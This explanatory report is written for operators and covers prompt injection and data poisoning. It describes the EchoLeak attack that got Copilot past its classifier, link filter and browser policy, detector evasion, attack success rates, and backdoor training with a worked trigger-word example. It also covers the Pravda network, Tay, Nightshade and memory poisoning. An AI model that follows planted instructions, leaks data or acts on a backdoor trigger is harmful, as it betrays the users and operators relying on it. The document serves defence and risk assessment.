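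Similar weaknesses are common. In the ACTION AI Institute's study, 8 of the 20 plugins failed to verify the chat history, and more than 1,500 websites used them. Lenovo's customer-service chatbot had a worse version of the display problem. According to the OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), researchers found that attackers could steal session cookies, the small files that keep people logged in. Lenovo has since patched the flaw. A December advisory from Drupal (2025), a widely used website-building system, describes how an attacker could plant a prompt injection in user-contributed content. The model's unfiltered answer could then run the attacker's code in someone else's browser. Cleaning the model's output before displaying it blocks this attack even if the injection succeeds.

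Eurostar's handling of the report was also a weakness. City AM says that Pen Test Partners wrote to the company on 11 June 2025 and again a week later but got no answer. By the time a colleague of Donald's reached Eurostar through LinkedIn, it had changed its reporting system and had no record of the first message. At one point Eurostar suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. An operator that publishes an address for reporting flaws needs someone to monitor it.

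### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for employees, reads their email, so outsiders can send it text even though they cannot ask it questions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, used this route to build an attack that became known as EchoLeak.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that depended on three conditions. The targeted employee had to have Copilot enabled with access to their messages and files, the attacker's email had to get through the normal spam filters, and the employee had to ask Copilot something that caused it to retrieve that email. The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for the model. When the employee later asked about internal matters, Copilot's answer included a reference to an outside resource with confidential details embedded in the address. The employee's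 software loaded the resource automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links and a browser policy restricting where content could load from. The researchers' attack got past all three because each safeguard covered only the forms of the problem that its designers had anticipated.

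Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. Microsoft also said that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. That is probably true, but outsiders cannot easily check it, because an employee hit by this attack would have seen at most a broken image.

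Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an attacker weaponising prompt injection to take data from a production system. This is a slight overstatement, because the only known attackers were researchers demonstrating a flaw. The attack was new in that the victim did not need to click, but the underlying technique was not. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen "in a dozen different products".

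Willison's explanation of why these attacks recur is more useful to an assessor than the details of any one attack. He describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out, all of which Copilot had. An operator can break the combination by removing whichever element the service needs least. Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping email from outside senders apart from internal documents, and they report that Microsoft's patches included options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. The drawback is that Copilot may then leave out something relevant that a customer wrote.

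### The case that prompt injection may be permanent

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a separate body from the Irish agency of the same name, doubts that better filters will ever be enough. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, made the argument in December 2025. (The NCSC does not disclose most of its employees' surnames.)

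SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's text into a command, and the database executes part of that text as if the website's programmers had written it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database cannot treat the text as a command.

David C argues that a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, because both reach it through the same channel and it does not distinguish between them when predicting the next word-fragment. Defences that label the data, or train the model to give it less weight, are attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Organisations should therefore design systems to limit the damage from a successful injection, and if they cannot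 tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

The history of SQL injection supports David C on the main point, but it also shows that developers do not always adopt a fix once it exists. By his account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described them. In 2023 criminals still used an SQL injection flaw in the file-transfer product MOVEit to steal data from thousands of organisations. An imperfect defence that a supplier switches on for every customer could protect more people than a perfect one that most developers never use.

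David C's claim is correct for the models that operators can buy today, which give no guarantee that planted text will be treated only as data. It does not prove that nobody could build a different kind of model. The security writer Schneier (2026) went further in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, saying "We know that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case." A commenter replied that the paper Schneier had linked to was about jailbreaks, and that models which don't work on one undifferentiated stream of text seem possible. The commenter has a point, but it does not refute David C's more careful "may never". Operators don't need to settle that dispute. How often attacks succeed against current models is more pressing, and the evidence on that has changed a good deal since David C's article.

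### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers train models to rank the instructions they receive, so that the operator's and the user's take priority over anything found in a document. In 2025 this looked like a weak defence. Only a reported 2% of attacks had succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained in this way, on a standard test called AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues then ran software that kept revising its attack until it worked, and reached a 96% success rate on the same test. The software used a lot of computing power, so 96% is not the chance that a stranger's first attempt would succeed. But it does mean the original 2% came from testing against attacks that were too easy.

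Later that year, the security company Gray Swan held a public contest in indirect injection with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

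Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers seldom know so much. However, the average includes many clumsy attempts, and someone who starts with a proven attack can do far better. When the researchers reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though some of the attacks had first succeeded on that model. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

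In July 2026 Anthropic published much more detailed figures in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5. All results below are for models using extended thinking, which means they write out their reasoning before answering. For the first two rows, Anthropic used attacks from a later round of the Gray Swan contest, chosen because they worked on several models. The safeguards in the last column are additional software around the model.

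| Model and setting | Attack conditions | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, mixed agent tasks | Fixed set of 1,130 attacks | 0.2% on one attempt; 2.0% within 15 | Not reported |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (OpenAI), same tasks | Same set, through the public service, which may include safeguards | 3.1% on one attempt; 20.0% within 15 | Not reported separately |
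| Claude Opus 5, coding | Automated attacker, 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts; 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts; 4 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | Automated attacker, 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts; 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts; 1 scenario |
| Claude Opus 5, web browsing | Professional testers' attacks, 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts; 11 scenarios | None |
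| Claude Mythos 5, web browsing | Same | 29.7% of attempts; 71 scenarios | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browsing | Same | 31.5% of attempts; 81 scenarios | 0.08% of attempts; 1 scenario |

The attack success rate fell sharply from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so models can evidently learn to tell instructions from data quite reliably, even though nothing in their construction guarantees it. That weakens the case for reading the NCSC's argument to mean that training is pointless. But a 0.2% success rate still falls short of the protection that parameterised queries give against SQL injection. At that rate, an attacker who sends one email to each of a thousand similar agents would expect about two successes.

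The share of attempts that succeed can also hide how many scenarios are vulnerable, which matters more. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at almost the same rate in coding and in operating a computer, but the coding successes were spread over a third of the scenarios, while the computer-operation successes all came from one. An operator whose service resembles that one scenario has a serious problem, while the other thirteen scenarios look fairly safe. Some of the targets in the GPT 5.6 Sol tests must also be much easier than others. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵), but the measured figure was 20%.

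An operator also cannot assume that an attack success rate measured in one setting applies in another, or that a more capable model is safer. Mythos 5 was about as robust as Opus 5 in coding but far less robust in web browsing. Anthropic's February 2026 figures for the older Opus 4.6 varied even more between settings. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Added safeguards reduced that last figure only to 57.1%.

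Anthropic was testing its own products and may have trained them with similar attacks in mind. But its competitors have published less. A VentureBeat comparison of models from spring 2026 found that Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings, OpenAI in one (using known attacks) and Google in none. An operator choosing a supplier may have to ask for these numbers or measure them itself. Better public evidence may be coming. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, says that Gray Swan held its contest repeatedly through August 2026 and describes a new public bug bounty targeting agents in production.

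### Detectors

A detector is a separate model that inspects text for signs of an attack before or after the main model handles it. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors using software that searches for successful attacks. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The software could see each detector's confidence score, which a sensible operator would hide, but people in a related contest also got past every detector. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text.

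Anthropic's results for web browsing look much better. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios when Anthropic used its strongest safeguards, which combine a detector on incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on this result, but notes that it depends on the safeguards being switched on. "Solved" is too strong, because zero failures in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test.

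Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer, because they stop unsophisticated attacks with few resources. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an attack, and he warns against buying from anyone who claims to "stop" prompt injection. Both positions are compatible with the newer results. Detectors are worth having because they reduce the number of successful attacks, but an operator should not give an agent dangerous powers just because a detector is in place.

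### Keeping hostile text away from powerful tools

David C prefers to use ordinary software to restrict what the system can do, whatever text the model produces. He endorses the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If a stranger may not read the personnel files, a model reading a stranger's email may not either.

One way to build this is with two models. The first receives only the user's request and plans the steps. The second reads the untrusted text but has no tools. It returns a value, such as a date or a name, that the surrounding software never treats as a command. A hostile email can still make the second model return the wrong date, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

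This is the closest thing language models have to a parameterised query, and it addresses part of the NCSC's pessimism. The model can still be confused, but some consequences of confusing it become impossible. The system also becomes less useful. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the person behind one such proposal acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

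How much usefulness the rule removes depends on the system's job. An executive's assistant has to read strangers' emails and consult confidential files to reply, and the rule forbids that combination. A public-facing chatbot usually serves one member of the public at a time. A housing chatbot handling a tenant's message needs to be able to book a repair at that tenant's home, but never to open a neighbour's file. Restricting it to what the tenant could already do on the council's website removes almost nothing useful and also limits direct injection. The rule becomes a serious restriction only when the council wants the same agent to work across many people's records, and the council can give that job to a separate system that the public cannot write to.

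Even a strict design of this kind controls only what the system does, not whether the text the model reads is true. If someone altered a council page to show a fraudster's phone number, the system would still pass that number to tenants, even though nobody had injected an instruction.

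## What data poisoning is and what it is not

The altered council page is an example of retrieval poisoning, which means planting false or hostile content in the documents a system fetches when it answers. People often call this data poisoning too. The council can fix it by correcting the page, but if the fraudster's number had entered the model through its training data, there might be no page to correct, and the council would probably need the developer's help. An operator that uses one name for both problems may choose the wrong fix.

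Data poisoning occurs when someone deliberately changes a model's training data and the trained model behaves differently as a result. ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) defines it similarly, and includes inserting new data, altering existing data and taking data from a source that was already poisoned. Deleting examples should also count, although Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that researchers have hardly studied it.

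Data poisoning is a deliberate act aimed at a model. If someone posts lies to deceive human readers and a developer later happens to collect the page, that person has polluted the training data but has not attacked the model. An attack succeeds only if it changes the model's behaviour, so a count of planted web pages, for example, measures only attempts.

### What attackers want and where the data gets in

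Some attackers want the model to work badly in general. In 2008, researchers showed that they could make a spam filter block legitimate mail by adding spam examples filled with words from ordinary emails to its training data. NIST notes that operators can usually detect this kind of general degradation because standard accuracy measures fall sharply.

A targeted error is harder to notice because the attacker changes only a few answers, such as the phone number of the council's payment line. A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Other attackers want to slant opinions, for instance by making a chatbot speak more favourably of one supplier or one side of a political dispute. Slant is hard to test for because there is often no correct answer to score against. An attacker can also combine these aims, for example by training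 in a slant that appears only when a trigger is present.

Poisoned data can enter at any stage of training. Some public datasets used for pretraining are lists of web addresses. NIST describes how an attacker could buy an address on the list and replace the content before the next developer downloads it. Fine-tuning data usually comes from far fewer people than pretraining data.

Human judgements of answers, known as preference data, often come from many people, and a dishonest rater can reward bad answers. NIST cites research in which poisoning this data made a secret word work as a universal jailbreak. User feedback is the most exposed because anyone who can use the system can contribute to it.

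### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose the council trains a small model to spot scam invoices (a simplified example with invented numbers). The model gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and flags the message as a scam if the total is above zero. Training adjusts the weights until the totals agree with the labels people gave to 10,000 past messages. Scams often contain "urgent" and "payment", so each word ends up with a weight of +2, and a message containing both words scores 4.

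Now a dishonest employee at the firm that labels the messages adds 40 scam invoices containing the word "heron" and labels them genuine. The training software has to bring the totals for those messages below zero, so it gives "heron" a weight of −6. This doesn't affect the other messages, because none of them contains the word, whereas lowering the weights of "urgent" and "payment" would make the model miss hundreds of ordinary scams. A scam with all three words now scores −2 and gets through, so the employee can send the council fake invoices that include "heron".

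The council tests the model on 1,000 genuine and fraudulent messages that it kept out of training. None of them mentions a heron, so the backdoored model gives exactly the same answers as a clean one would. Fendley and colleagues therefore treat performance on clean inputs and attack success rate as separate measures. A careful attacker wants both to be high, but an ordinary accuracy test measures only the first.

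A large language model has billions of weights and does more than add up scores for words, but it can learn the same kind of association. The trigger can also be subtler than a single word. Fendley and colleagues describe using a type of sentence structure as a trigger, and NIST mentions facial recognition systems that researchers poisoned using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Testers who don't know the trigger can't easily guess it, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases.

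### Problems that resemble data poisoning

Several other problems produce similar symptoms but need different remedies.

| Problem | What changes | Who needs access | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data, and through it the weights | Anyone who can write to data the developer will use | Remove the data and retrain, or go back to a clean earlier model |
| Direct tampering with weights | The weights | Someone who controls the training process or the model file | Replace the model with a copy from a trusted source |
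| Malware in a model file | The computer that opens the file | Someone who can supply or swap the file | Rebuild the computer and change any exposed passwords |
| Retrieval poisoning | Documents the system fetches | Someone with publishing rights, or any web author if the system searches the web | Correct or block the source and refresh stored copies |
| Memory poisoning | Notes the assistant has saved about a user | Someone who can get text into that user's conversation | Delete the notes |
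| Indirect prompt injection | The conversation in progress | Someone who can place text the model will read | Remove the text and reverse any actions |
| Natural data drift | The world the system deals with | Nobody | Update the training data or documents |
| Biased data with no attacker | Nothing; the data was skewed when the developer collected it | Nobody | Collect better data and retrain |

Tampering with a model's weights, which NIST calls model poisoning, can produce the same backdoor as poisoned data. Fendley and colleagues found that some researchers use "poisoning" for both. An investigator needs to distinguish them, because clean training records can't rule out later tampering with the weights. An operator also can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a downloaded model. NIST cites experiments in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety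 training.

Malware in a model file is a conventional software attack, in which harmful code runs on the operator's computer. The model itself may still answer every question correctly. MITRE's *ATlAS* (2026) treats running malicious code hidden in AI files as a different tactic from leaving poisoned data or a manipulated model behind. A malware scan that finds nothing suggests that the file's code is safe, but it is not evidence that the model has no backdoor.

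NIST classes the poisoning of a system's document store as a form of indirect prompt injection, since both involve planting text for the model to read. This makes sense when the planted text contains instructions, but is less helpful when the text is merely false, as on the altered council page. An operator needs to check that its documents are true as well as whether the model resists planted instructions.

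Memory poisoning differs from ordinary prompt injection mainly in how long it lasts. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, quotes David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, who says that an injection's effect typically disappears when the conversation ends, whereas a false fact in memory may resurface weeks later.

Drift can look like poisoning because both can make a system perform worse. If scammers stop writing "urgent" and start writing "overdue", the council's filter will get worse even though nobody has tampered with its data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests countering drift by periodically adding data from normal use to the training set. This is sensible, but it gives outsiders a way to add their own data. NIST describes this problem in systems that detect attacks on industrial machinery. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent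 sensor readings, so an attacker can feed in false readings until the detector treats them as normal. An operator that mistakes poisoning for drift could make the poisoning worse by retraining on more of the attacker's data.

### Tay

The Australian Cyber Security Centre presents Microsoft's Tay as a case of data poisoning, in which users tweeted abuse so that it would enter the chatbot's training data. This explains only part of Tay's behaviour. The Verge looked through the more than 96,000 tweets Tay had posted and found that many of the nastiest were copied from users (*Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole*, 2016). Anyone could make Tay repeat a message by telling it to "repeat after me".

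IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) also reports that users of the message board 4chan exploited this function, but adds that Tay picked up some of their language and used it unprompted. In an example both articles give, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay called Hitler the inventor of atheism in its reply.

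This shows that Tay could produce offensive tweets that nobody had dictated, but not that it had learned them from its abusers. Microsoft had trained Tay on public data before the launch, and the reply could have come from that data. Microsoft's own explanation, that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", fits both possibilities. None of these sources draws on Tay's training records, which would show which one is correct.

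Tay's copied tweets were closer to direct prompt injection. They were not data poisoning, because they required no change to the model, and Microsoft could have prevented them by removing the repeat function. Any abuse that Tay learned from users would be data poisoning, and removing the function would not have undone it. Microsoft would have had to restore an earlier version of the model and stop training on unfiltered tweets. O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad* lists Tay under both prompt injection and data poisoning, which is reasonable as long as the labels apply to different tweets.

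### Propaganda written for machines

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard believes its main audience is AI chatbots rather than people. This material can reach a chatbot's users either when the chatbot finds it through a web search or when a developer includes it in training data.

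NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts and had mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts repeatedly to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four of those used the site to support a false claim.

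The citations came from narrow questions that matched Pravda stories on subjects reputable media had barely covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which there is little reliable information, rather than successful manipulation. Their low figures are a useful corrective to NewsGuard's, but data voids and manipulation are compatible explanations, because writing about subjects that nobody else covers would be a good way to influence a chatbot. Because these chatbots could search the web, the citations are weak evidence of what was in their training data.

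*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, looked at training data more directly. It searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 had been in a single monthly collection of roughly two billion pages, they would have made up one page in 50,000. They could still matter for an obscure subject on which they make up most of the training data.

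Developers filter what they take from the archive, so a page in it may not end up in a model's training data. To look for signs of training, DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of a known article and checked whether the model completed it. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. It reproduced nothing from a site run by another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Most Pravda articles were too recent for the test, since the model's training data ended in December 2023.

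When a chatbot repeats a Pravda article it found by searching, this is retrieval poisoning, and the operator can block the site. Pravda's presence in Common Crawl is an attempt at data poisoning, but nobody has yet shown that it changed a model's behaviour. The RT article evidently influenced the model, but RT may have been writing for human readers, and completing an article is not the same as endorsing it in answer to a question. Developers can filter out both before training, but they have to keep updating the filter against a deliberate campaign because its organisers can register new websites.

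Operators and developers can address an ordinary false claim without completely retraining the model, although DFRLab says complete retraining is the only fix once harmful content is in the weights. An operator can give the model a correct document to answer from, or the developer can fine-tune it on better answers, though neither guarantees that the claim will never reappear.

### Artists who alter their images

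Two tools from the University of Chicago let artists alter their images in ways that people can barely see but that mislead a model trained on them. Glaze is meant to stop a model from learning to imitate the artist; Shan, Cryan and colleagues call it a "style cloak" in *Glaze*. The more aggressive Nightshade makes the model associate a word with the wrong kind of picture, so anyone who uses that word in a prompt could get the wrong images. This is possible because even an enormous training set contains fairly few images of any one concept, as Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) explain in *Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models*.

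Both are data poisoning when they work, since the artist deliberately changes images in order to change what a model learns. The artist's motive may be good, and the developer may have had no permission to use the images, which affects who should fix the problem and how. A developer could try to detect and clean the images, and the University of Cambridge reports that researchers have built a tool, LightShed, that gets around both protections. But unlike with a criminal attacker, the developer can also remove the reason for the attack, along with the poisoned data, by leaving out the work of artists who object or by paying for a licence to unaltered copies.

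### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Its researchers examined links in emails for 60 days and identified 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, including some in health and finance. All were legitimate businesses. Free software makes the buttons easy to add.

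Microsoft counted attempts, and says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours. But the method has an advantage over hiding instructions in a document, because the request arrives as though the user had typed it. Training a model to put the user's instructions above those in documents would therefore not help.

Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and classes it as memory poisoning. It is not data poisoning, because the model's weights stay the same and other users' assistants are unaffected. Retraining the model would be expensive and useless, since the instruction would still be in the user's saved notes. The user can delete it in the assistant's settings, and an employer can search its email for links that contain words like "remember" and "trusted source". It would become data poisoning if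 the developer trained a new model on conversations that the planted notes had influenced. The company's slogan could then end up in the weights, and deleting the notes would no longer remove it.

### Which deployments are exposed

Every chatbot built on a pretrained language model carries the risk of poisoned pretraining data, so most rows below list only the risks a design adds. Many systems fit more than one row. GOV.UK Chat does, for example, because it uses government pages and stores conversations.

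| Deployment | Exposure to data poisoning | Exposure to retrieval or memory poisoning | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented model with no documents or memory | The supplier's pretraining, fine-tuning and preference data | None | The supplier |
| Chatbot that answers from the operator's own pages | Nothing extra | Retrieval poisoning by anyone with publishing rights | The operator |
| Chatbot that searches the open web | Nothing extra | Retrieval poisoning by any web author | The operator, by blocking sites |
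| Assistant with stored memory | Nothing extra, unless the developer trains on conversations | Memory poisoning through links, documents or messages | The user or the operator |
| Downloaded open-weight model | The original developer's data; also tampering by whoever distributed the copy | None by itself | The operator, by changing to another copy or model |
| Model fine-tuned by the operator | The operator's examples and labels | None by itself | The operator, from clean data |
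| Chatbot that learns from ratings or conversations | Feedback from any user | None by itself | The operator, from a clean backup |
| Small model trained in-house, such as a scam filter | All its training data and labels, but no inherited pretraining data if the operator trains it from scratch | None by itself | The operator |

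## How feasible data poisoning is: the experimental evidence

The traditional reassurance about poisoned pretraining data is that developers use so much text that dilution would make one attacker's contribution harmless. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The effect of poison depends on its share of the training data.
2. Larger models train on more data, so poisoning them takes more documents.
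3. Outsiders cannot get that many documents into a developer's training data.
4. If a model does learn something from the poison, later training on clean data removes it.

If all of this is true, the risk shrinks as models grow. Researchers used to assume this in their experiments by giving the attacker a fixed share of the training data, such as the 0.1% that Yiming Zhang and colleagues used in 2024. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens (words or word-fragments), 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, more than most attackers could write and plant.

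### The number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the poisoned share of the training data matters by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models received more text, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smallest sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times.

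The poison was meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To detect the gibberish, the researchers measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work with 100.

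Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked just as well at about a twentieth of the share, so the first step of the dilution argument is wrong for this backdoor. An attacker would need 250 documents for the largest model, rather than the 155,000 that the old assumption implied.

The council's scam filter suggests a reason. Its backdoor depended on the word "heron", which appeared only in the poisoned invoices. Adding another 90,000 ordinary messages would not have weakened the backdoor much, because none of them would have contained that word. The same reasoning suggests that adding clean data should still work against a false claim on a well-covered subject, because the accurate pages would contradict the claim.

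Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, continued its training with between 0.1% and 5% poison, and found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

The finding also held for fine-tuning. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's public fine-tuning service, gave a similar result. An operator that fine-tunes on customer conversations therefore cannot assume that a large dataset protects it from a few persistent abusers.

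A fixed number of poisoned samples is not always enough, however. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, success depended on the percentage of the data that was poisoned, rather than the number of poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues also planted only simple behaviours, and they say that more complicated ones might need more data.

The researchers also tested part of the argument's last step by training the language-switching models on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They had only three mixtures to compare, so they did not propose a rule. They also did not fine-tune their pretrained models into chatbots, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

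### Getting past collection and filtering

Souly and colleagues could put poison directly into the training data, but an outsider has to get it there through the public web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could feasibly do this by buying web addresses that datasets pointed to or by editing Wikipedia. They estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would affect about 0.27% of Dolma, a pretraining dataset. They did not test whether the altered text would get past the filters that developers apply after collection.

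In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much poison posted in the comment sections of ordinary websites would reach a training dataset. To avoid harming real sites, they took pages that Common Crawl had already collected, replaced existing comments with planted ones, and processed the pages with the software behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. They then multiplied the shares that passed each stage to get the overall share that would survive.

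| Stage | Share that passes | What stops the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% of 181,857 pages | No sign of comments on the page |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | Software that strips out menus and other clutter |
| The page survives filtering | 5.5% | Rules on length and repetition, a check for English, and a quality score |

The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13% of pages. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post on only about 6,500, which an ordinary spam operation could easily do.

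Several assumptions behind this figure favour the attacker. Graf and colleagues count a page as open to attack if it shows signs of a comment section, whether or not a stranger can post there. In their breakdown by platform, only 23% of pages with comments had a form that people could use without an account. An attacker restricted to those forms would need to search about 840,000 pages to place the same number of comments, and moderators or spam filters would remove some of those comments. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the crawler never revisits the page after the comment appears.

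Other assumptions could be wrong in either direction. The filtering rate comes from one open dataset, and commercial developers may filter more or less strictly. Graf and colleagues tried using a language model to improve the wording of planted comments over several rounds, but this did not significantly increase the comments' survival rate. An attacker who knew a particular developer's sources might still do better by choosing sites carefully.

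The main problem with the figure of 190,000 is that it combines two different kinds of poison. The threshold of 250 comes from documents averaging 1,680 tokens, many of them gibberish, whereas the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. 250 such comments may not have the same effect as 250 of those documents.

Gibberish may also be easier to remove. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, while planted claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore best removes the kind of poison with the strongest evidence of working in small numbers. The estimate of 0.13% is useful evidence about collection and filtering, but the figure of 190,000 pages is not a measurement of how many pages an attacker would have to plant.

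Advertisers can use automated exchanges to place text on thousands of websites without asking the owners, but this proved not to be a workable way to get poisoned text into Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running it, and most slots are still empty at that point.

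They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser so that the advertisements would appear. About three-quarters of the slots filled with separate frames that the text-collecting software could not read. Some slots contained readable text, but it was Google's own topic suggestions and stray computer code, and none came from advertisers. An assessor who knew only that anyone can buy an advertisement would have badly overestimated this risk.

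### A planted preference that faded

If poison reaches the training data, a chatbot's developer will still fine-tune the model before the public uses it. Graf and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affects poisoned models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used poison that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

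With 0.1% poisoned data, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples reduced this difference from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The largest model kept about 14% of the original effect, while the smallest kept about 40%. The researchers used only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, so a remaining difference of two or three points could easily be noise.

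This supports the view that later training removes the effect of poison, and suggests that it does so better in larger models. The experiment also used far more poison than Souly and colleagues did. At 0.1%, the largest model was trained on about 52 million poisoned tokens, more than a hundred times as many as the 250 gibberish documents contained.

### A planted command that persisted

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found nearly the opposite. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. This training included fine-tuning on examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks.

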